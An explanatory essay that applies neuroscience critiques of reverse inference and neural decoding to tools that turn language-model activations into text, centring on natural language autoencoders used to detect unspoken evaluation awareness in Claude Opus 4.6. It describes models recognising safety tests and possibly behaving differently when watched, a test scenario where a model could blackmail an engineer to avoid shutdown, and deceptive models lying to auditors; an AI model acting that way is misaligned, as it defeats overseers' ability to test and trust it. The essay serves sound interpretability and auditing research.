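# What critiques of neural decoding in neuroscience imply for decoding AI activations into text

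## How text is decoded from brains and from language models

Neural decoding means inferring what a person perceives, says or intends to say from recordings of their brain activity. A computer program learns from examples which patterns of activity go with which words, then assigns words to new patterns. In recent years, researchers in AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have built similar tools for language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. While processing text, a language model computes long lists of numbers, which these tools turn into words or sentences.

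A decoder can produce a correct sentence for several reasons, and only some of them reveal anything about the brain or model under study. Neuroscientists have argued for about twenty years over how to tell those reasons apart, and researchers have now begun the same argument about language models.

### What brain recordings measure

Every recording method measures a physical trace of neural activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the voltages that large groups of neurons produce together. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields that accompany neural currents. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which change a few seconds after nearby neurons are active.

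The recording methods differ greatly in speed and coverage. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists representative set-ups: 128 EEG electrodes read 1,024 times a second, 208 MEG sensors read 1,000 times a second, and an fMRI scanner that images the brain every two seconds in cubes 2.6 millimetres on a side. A speaker says several words between two fMRI images, so fMRI decoders usually aim at the gist of a passage. One study in the survey took 30,000 readings a second from 256 surgically implanted microelectrodes, but only in one small part of the cortex involved in speech movements.

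Recordings also contain signals that do not come from the brain. Scalp electrodes pick up eye movements and muscle tension, and the vibration of a person's own voice can leave a copy of the speech in recordings from implanted electrodes. A decoder trained on such a recording may succeed partly by using the sound. Ten of the 22 reports that Yang and colleagues examined for this problem described a check for it.

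### Decoders and encoding models

A decoder is any procedure that takes a measured internal state and outputs a label or text. To build one, researchers collect recordings and pair each with the content that went with it, such as the word a volunteer was hearing at the time. A training algorithm then adjusts the decoder until its outputs match the known contents as closely as possible. A flexible decoder can memorise its training pairs, including their noise, so researchers test it on held-out recordings, which were not used in training, and compare its score with chance. If fifty words are equally common, guessing is right 2 percent of the time, so a decoder that reliably scores 20 percent on held-out recordings has found some regularity.

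The meaning of a decoder's score depends on the held-out data and the task. If volunteers hear the same story in training and testing, the decoder can do well by recognising the story, so its score is little evidence of how well it decodes new sentences. Picking the right passage from a list, recovering the gist and transcribing exact words are different achievements, although all of them produce text. A system that chooses among ten stored sentences outputs a fluent sentence even when it chooses the wrong one.

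Training a decoder also requires labels. When a volunteer listens to a story, researchers know what was said and when, but they have no such record of silent inner speech. So they usually tell the volunteer which word to imagine, and then have to make sure that the decoder is not picking up the brain's response to the instruction.

An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting brain activity from a description of the content, such as the meanings of the words in a story. Researchers test it by comparing its predictions with held-out recordings. Yang and colleagues cite work in which word meanings predicted fMRI responses across wide areas of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex. They also cite work that took the description of the story from inside a language model.

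In the notation of probability, with *s* for the content and *r* for the recording, a decoder estimates p(*s* | *r*), the probability of the content given the recording. An encoding model describes p(*r* | *s*), the probability of the recording given the content. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(*s* | *r*) ∝ p(*r* | *s*) × p(*s*)

The last term is the expectation about the content before any measurement. For a decoder that writes text, this is an estimate of which sentences people are likely to say. Encoding models and decoders are also judged by different standards. An encoding model has to account for the recorded activity itself, and its errors show how much of that activity the description leaves unexplained. A decoder only needs recordings to differ enough for it to tell their contents apart, and can ignore everything else in them.

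### How a language model turns text into activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a fixed table. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the list at "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the list at each position separately.

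Neither part overwrites what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe each layer as an addition. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it comes to this:

activation after layer *k* = activation after layer *k* − 1 + attention output of layer *k* + MLP output of layer *k*

An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer and one position. By this equation, it is the sum of the starting list and everything the layers up to that point have added. The same numbers carry information about the current word, the earlier text and the coming word. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a large table, the unembedding matrix, to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

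The largest version of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has 48 layers. Each layer produces an activation, a list of 1,600 numbers, for every token in the prompt, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 48,000 activations. Researchers with access to the model can copy any activation exactly, but they cannot interpret it just by looking at the numbers, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things.

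The simplest decoder for activations is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property, such as whether a sentence's tone is positive or negative. A probe works much like a brain decoder with a fixed set of labels. The researcher has to choose the property in advance and find labelled examples of it.

### From the logit lens to natural language autoencoders

Activation-to-text methods loosen that restriction. The first to become well known was the logit lens of 2020, which applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from the middle of the model to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model is given the sequence A B C A B. The token C enters the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and ranks first at the end. Because the logit lens only ranks single tokens, its output cannot express a complex idea.

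*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model as the decoder. The method copies an activation from the target model, the model under study, into a second run on a different prompt. One prompt repeats words in a pattern (cat → cat, hello → hello) and ends in a question mark. The copied activation replaces the question mark, and the model continues the pattern by naming what the activation contains. Two months later, *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) put the activation where a message would stand in a prompt and asked the model to repeat or summarise the message, which produced whole sentences. Neither method requires training when a model decodes its own activations.

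Pan and colleagues added training the same year. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), they defined LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and fine-tuned a language model to do it. A language model that takes activations and writes text about them is called a verbalizer. Activation oracles, introduced in December 2025, are verbalizers trained on a wider mix of questions so that they can answer questions unlike those in their training. For example, a researcher can give an oracle activations from a model trained to conceal a word and ask what the word is.

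*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which do not need a question about the activation. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate rebuilding.

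*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the word "reader" for any method that turns an activation into text, from the logit lens to the autoencoders. In nearly all of these methods, an activation, sometimes with a question, goes into a language model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of writing, and the model produces text. Brain decoders that write sentences share this arrangement. Yang and colleagues describe them as combining the neural measurement, the paired training data and a model of plausible output, which supplies structure that the recording does not fully determine.

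The decoded sentence does not show which parts came from the activation and which the language model added. Chen and colleagues give the example of an activation that their method reads as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may contain that whole thought, or only Mount Everest, with the rest added by a language model that completes sentences in familiar ways. Ghandeharioun and colleagues similarly warn that in Patchscopes, the computation after the activation is copied can add information, so the activation itself may not have stored everything in the output. The logit lens can add much less, because it is little more than one matrix multiplication.

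### Four claims in one decoded sentence

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a natural language autoencoder on one of these conversations. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model had written any, and suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker of English whose first language was Russian. In short, the decoded text amounted to "the model thinks the user is Russian". Someone who reads that sentence could draw any of four conclusions from it:

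- **The decoder can predict this.** Across many conversations, the decoder outputs "Russian" for Russian users more reliably than guessing would.
- **The state carries this information.** The target model's activations differ between Russian and other users, by enough for some decoder to tell them apart.
- **The system represents it.** Some state inside the target model stands for the user's being Russian, and later processing responds to that state because of the information it carries.
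- **The system uses it.** That state contributed to the behaviour in question, here the switch to Russian.

A decoder can predict correctly without getting the answer from the state. If most users in a test are Russian, a decoder that always outputs "Russian" will score well. A leading question can also help a decoder guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an activation oracle, asked directly whether the model represented the user as Russian, could guess a plausible answer. Their autoencoder received no such hint, which they consider an advantage. Guessing is easier to detect in tests with a known mix of answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes such a test, using English essays by writers with nine different native languages. If all nine were equally common, blind guessing would be right 11 percent of the time.

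A state can also carry information from which the target model has drawn no conclusion. Anthropic's December 2025 post on activation oracles considers a model that represents various facts about a user but never infers from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might make that inference itself. The same could happen in the Russian case. A dropped article and a mention of vodka would both leave traces in the activations, and a capable verbalizer could draw the conclusion from them. Barez and colleagues note that activations can also contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

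A model may represent something without that representation causing a particular output. It might represent the user as Russian, choose its examples accordingly, and still switch languages for an unrelated reason.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evidence supports some of these claims better than others. They examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the new language before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The verbalizer would be unlikely to produce that pattern by guessing, so the activations very probably carried some information about the language. The Russian conversation contained the word "vodka", but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers later found faulty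 training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

Those examples explain the behaviour well, but they don't show whether the model represented anything about the user. A model trained on such pairs could learn to go straight from small cues in the prompt to a response in Russian. Its activations would then encode only "the response will be in Russian", and a verbalizer that draws on human reasons for changing languages might describe this as a belief about the user. Early mentions of Russian would not distinguish the two accounts, since both predict them. Checking the user's passport would not help either, because the verbalizer's sentence is about what the model believes, and the model can be wrong about its user.

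How much of this matters depends on the use. A speech prosthesis, which turns the attempted speech of a paralysed person into text or sound, needs only the first claim, because its user wants the output to match the intended sentence. It helps if the decoder uses patterns in English to repair a garbled word. Signals from outside the brain can help too. Yang and colleagues observe that muscle activity can serve as a control in one study and as a useful input in another, depending on the claim. The predictions must still hold for sentences that the user chooses freely and that were not given to the decoder in advance.

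Auditing a model usually requires more than this. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the models recognised safety tests without saying so in their output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26 percent of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in under 1 percent of ordinary conversations. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave differently elsewhere. But this concern applies only if the model represents the situation as a test and acts on that representation. If the activations carried only the typical format of a benchmark problem, and the verbalizer, trained on text about benchmarks, supplied the word "evaluation", the percentages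 could be the same but would give no reason to distrust the model's good behaviour.

Auditors can also read the conversation itself. They hope the activations will give them privileged information, the term Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) use in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* for facts about a model that can be learned from its internal states but not by prompting it.

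An auditor who treats decoded text only as a lead needs less evidence that the text is accurate. In the language-switching case, the descriptions led the researchers to the training data, where they could inspect the faulty examples whether or not the model had ever represented its user as Russian.

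## Reverse inference from a measurement to a mental state

Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a particular mental process or state from a measurement. In brain imaging, the measurement is usually activity in one region. For example, when the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, becomes active during a task, researchers may conclude that the volunteers found the task rewarding, because earlier studies found the same activity when people received rewards. Someone also makes a reverse inference if they read a description decoded from a model's activations and conclude that the model thinks its user is Russian.

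*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, a 2006 paper by the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, described an "epidemic" of reverse inference in fMRI papers. In one of its examples, researchers found that the striatum of rats was more active while they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quotes political commentary on brain scans of American voters, which treated activity in a region called the insula as evidence of disgust at the presidential candidate John Edwards.

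### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

In a reverse inference, researchers start from the finding that region A is active when people engage process P. They then observe activity in A during a study and conclude that the participants engaged P. This conclusion would follow only if A were never active without P, but other processes may activate A as well.

Activity in A can still be evidence for P, in the way that clouds are evidence for rain. In Poldrack's weather example, it rains on 20 percent of days, 30 percent of days are cloudy, and every rainy day is cloudy. Seeing clouds then raises the probability of rain from 20 to 67 percent, although a third of cloudy days stay dry. Poldrack applied the same calculation, Bayes' rule, to brain activity:

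p(P | A) = p(A | P) × p(P) / [p(A | P) × p(P) + p(A | not P) × p(not P)]

Here p(P) is the prior, the probability that people engage the process in this task before anyone looks at the scan. The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of P after the scan = [p(A | P) / p(A | not P)] × odds of P before the scan

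The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, also known as the Bayes factor. It is how many times more probable the activity is when P occurs than when it does not. A region can respond reliably to a process, and the ratio can still be 1. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, quote an example from the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni, in which a difficult memory task activates part of the prefrontal cortex 80 percent of the time. If tasks involving pain, emotion and other kinds of memory also activate it 80 percent of the time, activity there is no evidence for any one of them.

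### The example of Broca's area

Poldrack estimated the likelihood ratio using BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. He placed a cube 20 millimetres wide over a point in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language, and counted how often studies had reported activity inside the cube.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
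|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The likelihood ratio is 19.1 / 8.5, or about 2.3. If language processing is as likely as not before the scan, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2.3:1, a probability of 0.69. By a common statistical convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a ratio of 10 or more is strong.

A prior of 0.5 is too high for most reverse inferences, because researchers mostly resort to them when the experiment was not designed to engage the process in question, and so have less reason to expect it. With a prior of 0.1, activity in the cube raises the probability of language processing only to 0.2. Of the 365 comparisons that activated the cube, more than half did not involve language. Inactivity is even weaker evidence. About four in five language comparisons left the cube inactive, so inactivity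 lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47.

These figures depend on how the researcher draws the region. The ratio rose to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 millimetres. As anatomists often outline it, Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube. The figures also depend on how the BrainMap database categorised experiments. It used broad headings such as "language" and "attention", while psychologists usually want to infer something narrower. The "other" column contains whatever else neuroscientists happened to study. If they had run more experiments on music or on planning movements, the share of other comparisons that activate Broca's area might have been different.

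Poldrack suggested strengthening such an inference by either measuring something more selective, such as a smaller region or a whole network of regions, or raising the prior probability of the mental state with independent evidence. As an example of such evidence, he cited a study of moral dilemmas in which Greene and colleagues inferred emotion from brain activity. The volunteers also took longer to approve of harming someone in person than to disapprove of it, while the opposite was true in other dilemmas. The researchers read the slower approvals as a sign of emotional conflict. These reaction times made the emotional interpretation more plausible independently of the scans.

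### Inferences that need less selectivity

Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, proposed starting from the theories instead. If two experimental conditions differ in some mental process according to one theory but not another, qualitatively different patterns of brain activity between the conditions favour the first theory. This holds even if the regions involved are not selective for a particular mental process.

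Henson's example concerns recognition memory. People sometimes remember seeing a word in a list along with details of the occasion, and sometimes just know that they saw it. In one theory, these experiences are strong and weak versions of the same memory signal, while in another they involve two separate processes. In a brain scanner, "remember" judgments produced more activity in a region at the back of the brain, and "know" judgments produced more in the right frontal cortex. A difference in the strength of one signal does not easily explain why one region's activity rises as the other's falls, so the result seemed to favour two processes.

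But the right frontal activity could also have come from people double-checking uncertain answers. Henson and his colleagues ran another experiment, in which people rated their confidence. If the region tracked memory strength, its activity should have changed steadily from "confidently new" to "confidently old", whereas if it tracked checking, its activity should have been highest for uncertain answers, whether "new" or "old". The results matched the checking prediction. The first experiment could not have shown this, because its weak memories were also the ones people were uncertain about. Henson concluded that forward inferences always depend on which theories are being compared, and that someone can always propose another theory.

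Other defences keep the original direction of inference but draw a weaker conclusion. Calzavarini and Cevolani report that the philosopher Machery recast reverse inference in 2014 as a statement about likelihoods alone. On this view, the BrainMap counts show that activity in Broca's area favours "language" over "not language" by 2.3 to 1, and no prior is needed. However, this result no longer gives the probability that a person was processing language.

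Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, restricted the inference to a single task. If a hundred studies have used almost the same task, they can show what activity in a region means during that task, even if it means many other things in other tasks. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, replied when the article first appeared online. He agreed with the analysis and objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which he had never used and which had begun to appear in peer reviews. But he pointed out that researchers rarely make the inference within a familiar task and almost always make it where they do not know what to expect.

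### Larger databases and better decoders

Poldrack's remedy was to quantify the inference using far more data. He, Yarkoni and others built Neurosynth, which automatically scans published papers and links the terms each paper uses often to the brain coordinates the paper reports. By the time of Calzavarini and Cevolani's article, it covered more than 14,000 studies. For any point in the brain, Neurosynth estimates how probable each term is given activity there, using a prior of 0.5 for every term. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues later built a decoder that interprets patterns across the whole brain and can take prior information into account (*Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, 2017).

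Even with more data, researchers disagreed about what they could conclude. In 2015 Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is selective for pain. They compared pain with three other candidates and found that it had the highest z-scores, a measure of statistical significance. Yarkoni objected in *Still not selective* that a z-score does not measure support for a reverse inference. A high z-score means that researchers can be confident that the region and the term are associated, even if only weakly.

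In Poldrack's counts for Broca's area, the difference between 19.1 and 8.5 percent has a z-score of about 8.5 if each comparison is treated as an independent observation. The difference is therefore almost certainly not due to chance, but the likelihood ratio is only 2.3. With ten times as many studies and the same percentages, the z-score would rise to about 27 and the likelihood ratio would stay the same. Yarkoni also noted that pain appears in 3.5 percent of the studies and memory in 16 percent, a difference that is lost when the priors are set equal. He said that activity in the region reveals "almost nothing" about pain in a particular study.

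Calzavarini and Cevolani think this is too pessimistic, and distinguish two uses of reverse inference. The strong form gives a reason to accept a conclusion, and Lieberman and Eisenberger used it this way. The weak form only selects or suggests hypotheses for further tests. A low likelihood ratio does little harm there, since a wrong suggestion only leads to one more experiment. As an example of the weak form, Calzavarini and Cevolani describe a Neurosynth study that unexpectedly linked part of the striatum to working memory and arithmetic, functions that researchers usually look for in the cortex.

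A decoder trained on patterns of activity might seem to avoid the problem of inferring a mental state from activity in a single region. The 2014 article *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* presents decoding as a step towards "principled reverse inference". Some philosophers also point out that a decoder learns from recordings from the same experiment, so it does not rely on other studies' findings about a region.

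In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues that decoders are good at predictive reverse inference but not at functional reverse inference. A predictive inference needs only a reliable sign of a mental process, while a functional inference also needs the measured activity to carry out that process. Many medical signs meet only the first requirement, such as a blood test that reveals diabetes without measuring its cause. Similarly, if one brain area performs a process and a second area is always active at the same time, a decoder can detect the process from either area.

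A decoder's accuracy does not show whether a brain area performs the mental process being studied or only carries information related to it. If volunteers respond differently in two tasks, a decoder may tell the tasks apart from activity in the motor cortex, which controls movement, even though the researchers care about the thinking that came before the response. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* mentions a study that could decode the processing of rewards and penalties from 30 percent of the small volumes in the scan, in almost every major division of the brain. Few neuroscientists would conclude that the function of all these areas is to process reward. Researchers also can't simply look up which areas a decoder relied on. In one experiment Weiskopf cites, adjusting a setting to make the decoder's map of important areas more reproducible lowered its accuracy from about 72 percent to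 50 percent.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

The output of a natural language autoencoder is much richer than a brain map, but inferring a belief from that output is still a reverse inference. The clearest example is Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of that belief in decoded text. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding calls to software tools, and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each. A language model grader then judged whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation. If any of the 50 did, the transcript counted as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97 percent of the time.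 A separate grader checked whether the model had mentioned a test in its own output.

They applied this procedure under three manipulations, each of which should change how strongly the model believes that it is being tested:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared transcripts from seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with transcripts from real use.
- **Steering.** They added a vector to the model's activations to push it towards or away from awareness of a test. They had built the vector from the difference between activations on a prompt saying that the model was undergoing testing and activations on a matched prompt.
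- **Realistic rewrites.** For eleven evaluations, they had Claude rewrite the prompts to look more like real use. A multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it.

In real coding sessions from inside Anthropic, the procedure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, or 4 percent. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Steering towards awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and steering away lowered it. The rate was equal or lower on the rewritten prompts for all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

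In one evaluation, however, the model mentioned the test in its own output more often than the decoded text did. The evaluation puts the model in a simulated company where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attributed this result mainly to sampling, since a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. But they also found that descriptions of tokens right beside such a remark did not express awareness of the test. So, as with an inactive Broca's area, the lack of any mention in the decoded text is weak evidence that the model noticed nothing.

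### What the flag rates measure

These rates give a likelihood ratio, but not the one an auditor needs. Take SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic reported signs of awareness on 26 percent of problems. The coding sessions from real use are the natural comparison:

p(flag | benchmark) / p(flag | real coding session) = 26 / 4 = 6.5

A flag is therefore moderate evidence that a coding transcript comes from a benchmark. If half the transcripts in a collection are benchmark problems, a flag raises the probability from 50 to 87 percent. If only one in a hundred is, a flag raises it to about 6 percent. The ratio is uncertain because the 4 percent comes from only two transcripts. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.5 and 14 percent, which would put the ratio between about 2 and about 50. An evaluation that barely passes the 5 percent mark has a ratio of only 1.25 against these sessions.

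All of this is about where the transcript came from, which the researchers already knew. For a conclusion about the model's belief, they would need to know how often the procedure flags transcripts in which the model has the belief and how often it flags transcripts in which it does not. No one has sorted transcripts that way. The observed rate mixes the two:

p(flag | benchmark) = p(flag | belief, benchmark) × p(belief | benchmark) + p(flag | no belief, benchmark) × p(no belief | benchmark)

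The left side is 26 percent, and nothing on the right side is known. Very different situations would produce the same figure:

| Hypothetical situation | Transcripts with the belief | Flag rate with the belief | Flag rate without it | Overall flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flag detects the belief perfectly | 26% | 100% | 0% | 26% |
| The model always has the belief, and the flag usually misses it | 100% | 26% | does not apply | 26% |
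| The model never has the belief, and the flag responds to benchmark format | 0% | does not apply | 26% | 26% |
| The flag responds to both | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% |

In the last row, the likelihood ratio for the belief is 4. In the third row, a flag is no evidence of the belief, although it is still good evidence that the transcript is a benchmark problem.

Counting a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test also makes the rates hard to interpret. If mentions were independent from one token to the next, a transcript rate of 26 percent would require a mention in only about one description in 170. If one description in 100 mentioned a test, the rule would flag 39 percent of transcripts. Mentions probably cluster within transcripts, so the true share of descriptions that mention a test may be higher, but the transcript rate still doesn't measure how convinced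 the model is that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary, do not claim that the rates are calibrated, and recommend using them only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### A belief about being tested, or a response to artificial prompts

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the manipulations do not show that the model holds the belief described in the transcript. They accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between evaluations and real use. But a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it has the format of a benchmark, would respond to the same manipulations in the same direction, so the word "evaluation" might come from the verbalizer.

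Some of the descriptions that the grader counted as showing awareness fit this alternative well. One describes the text as "Consistent with swebench task format", and another mentions a "GPQA-style question", referring to a well-known set of difficult science problems. The researchers tried to separate references to a benchmark from descriptions of a task's format, and said that this was the hardest part of designing the grader. But a student might paste in an old GPQA problem, and the model could recognise the style without believing that anyone is testing it. Another source of error appears in the two flagged coding sessions, where "evaluation" was the topic of conversation.

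Other descriptions are harder to explain by the prompt's format. In the blackmail scenario, one suggests that the model thinks "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that individual claims in decoded text are often false, and recommend looking for recurring themes. The theme here, that the scenario is constructed, is close to the artificiality that Šekrst and Geld have in mind.

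Three other results support the belief, beyond the comparison between benchmarks and real use. The researchers included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. These resemble many safety tests in subject matter, yet the rate of decoded awareness stayed low, so the procedure does not simply respond to harmful topics. Steering also changed the rates while the prompt stayed the same, which would not be expected if the rates depended only on the prompt's appearance. On three evaluations, steering away from awareness reduced both the decoded signs and the model's own remarks about being tested, so in those cases at least, the vector affected something that also influences what the model says about its situation.

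Steering does not settle the matter, though. The researchers built the vector from a prompt about testing, so it probably represents the general idea of a test as well as any belief about the present conversation. They also added it at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so part of the change in the descriptions may come from the verbalizer describing the added vector. And the decline in the model's own remarks in three evaluations is weak evidence about the evaluations in which it never made any.

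Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also explain why they do not ask the model afterwards whether it was being tested. A model that rereads the whole transcript might make connections between clues that it had not made while responding, and a deceptive model might lie. The verbalizer receives only one activation at a time, so they expect it to add fewer conclusions of its own. They present this as speculation, and elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle infer things that the activation does not contain.

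The decoded text gives auditors good reason to suspect that the model recognises certain tests, which is a weak reverse inference in Calzavarini and Cevolani's terms. Saying that the model believed it was being tested is a strong reverse inference. Šekrst and Geld note that the usual advice, to treat decoded text as a hypothesis and check it by other means, is hardest to follow in the very cases where developers want the tool. In the language-switching case, the researchers could look for faulty training data, but a belief about being tested leaves no comparable record.

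### A comparison that would separate them

What Henson did for memory strength and checking suggests a way forward, which is to find conditions in which the two explanations predict different results. In the existing data, prompts that look artificial are nearly always tests, and prompts that look natural are nearly always real. Even the realistic rewrites change both things at once, since a more natural prompt should also make the model less suspicious. An informative experiment would vary them separately:

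| | Model has reason to expect a test | Model has reason to expect real use |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt looks like a benchmark** | Standard evaluation | Student checking answers to old exam questions |
| **Prompt looks natural** | Natural request with a hidden sign of a test | Ordinary conversation |

The flags should be common throughout the top row if they follow the prompt's appearance, and in the left-hand column if they follow the model's belief. Examples for the top right are easy to find, because people paste exam questions and coding exercises into chatbots. The researchers would need conversations whose context makes the real purpose obvious, since a model could otherwise mistake a student's question for a test.

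The bottom left is harder because telling the model that it is in a test would put the word "test" into the prompt, and the verbalizer might only be repeating it. Researchers could instead train one copy of the model on documents saying that requests from a fictional company always come from testers, and a second copy on documents saying that the company is an ordinary customer. Both copies would then receive the same natural-looking requests, signed with the company's name. One verbalizer might work for both copies' activations, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers transfer well between differently trained versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully.

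Because the two copies would get identical prompts, the prompts' appearance could not explain a difference in flag rates. Suppose the procedure flagged 40 percent of transcripts from the first copy and 8 percent from the second. If the training had given only the first copy the belief, the likelihood ratio for the belief would be 5. A sceptic could still say that the first copy merely associates the company with testers and has not concluded that it is being tested now. To answer that, the researchers would have to show that the copy also acts as if it were being tested, for instance by following this company's requests more strictly than the same requests from another company.

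## Why decodable information need not be represented

Even a decoder that identifies every word a person hears might rely on activity that the rest of the brain does not use. Neuroscientists therefore distinguish between what an outside observer can decode from neural activity and what that activity represents.

### Information, representation and use

A state carries information about a feature of the world if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For a feature *s* whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

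H(*s*) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. The information that a state *r* carries about *s*, called their mutual information, is the difference between the uncertainty before and after someone learns *r*:

I(*s*; *r*) = H(*s*) − H(*s* | *r*)

By this definition, most things carry information about many other things. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the factory that printed it. A driver uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

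Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, similarly define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. A state carries information about something if the two are statistically related. The system uses that information if its later processing gets it from that state, which requires the state to have a causal effect on the processing.

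Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for representations into four kinds. Their running example is a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The feature *s* is ripeness, *r* is the activity in some part of the brain, and *n* is any other feature, such as colour. Three kinds of evidence have formulas:

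sensitivity = I(*s*; *r*) / H(*s*)

specificity = I(*s*; *r*) / H(*r*)

invariance = 1 − I(*n*; *r* | *s*) / H(*r* | *s*)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the activity removes. Specificity is the share of the activity's variation that goes with ripeness. Invariance is high if the activity does not depend on colour among equally ripe apples. Functionality, another name for use, means that the person's decision depends on this activity for its information about ripeness. Statistics alone cannot establish functionality, because two things can vary together without either affecting the other.

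A decoder's accuracy gives only a minimum for sensitivity, because a better decoder might extract more from the same activity. If half the apples are ripe and a decoder is right 90 percent of the time for ripe and unripe apples alike, about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the sensitivity is at least 0.53. But accuracy is little guide to the other three. If the ripe apples are mostly red, a decoder can predict ripeness from activity that represents only colour. Pohl and colleagues would repeat the experiment with a variety that can be green when ripe. If the activity represents only colour, it would carry no information about ripeness among apples of the same colour.

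### The retina

The retina is an extreme case of high sensitivity. Everything a person can learn about a face by looking at it must pass through the retina. By the data processing inequality, a later stage in a causal chain cannot carry more information about the face than an earlier one. If sensitivity were enough for representation, the retina would represent faces at least as well as any brain area that depends on it.

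Neuroscientists don't say that the retina represents faces. Its cells respond to light in small patches of the image, and the whole pattern of responses shifts when the face moves or the lighting changes, so its invariance is very low. The retina passes a crude test of use, since people cannot recognise faces by sight without it. But the areas that respond to faces receive their information only after much further processing, so the format of the information matters as well as its presence.

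Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain that one photo of a cat and one of a dog produce different patterns in the retina, so a simple decoder can learn to tell the two photos apart. But the retinal patterns for cats and dogs in general are "hopelessly entangled", so the decoder should fail on photos of other cats and dogs. Researchers can find out whether a brain area separates cats from dogs only by testing the decoder on new cats and dogs, however many photos they use in training.

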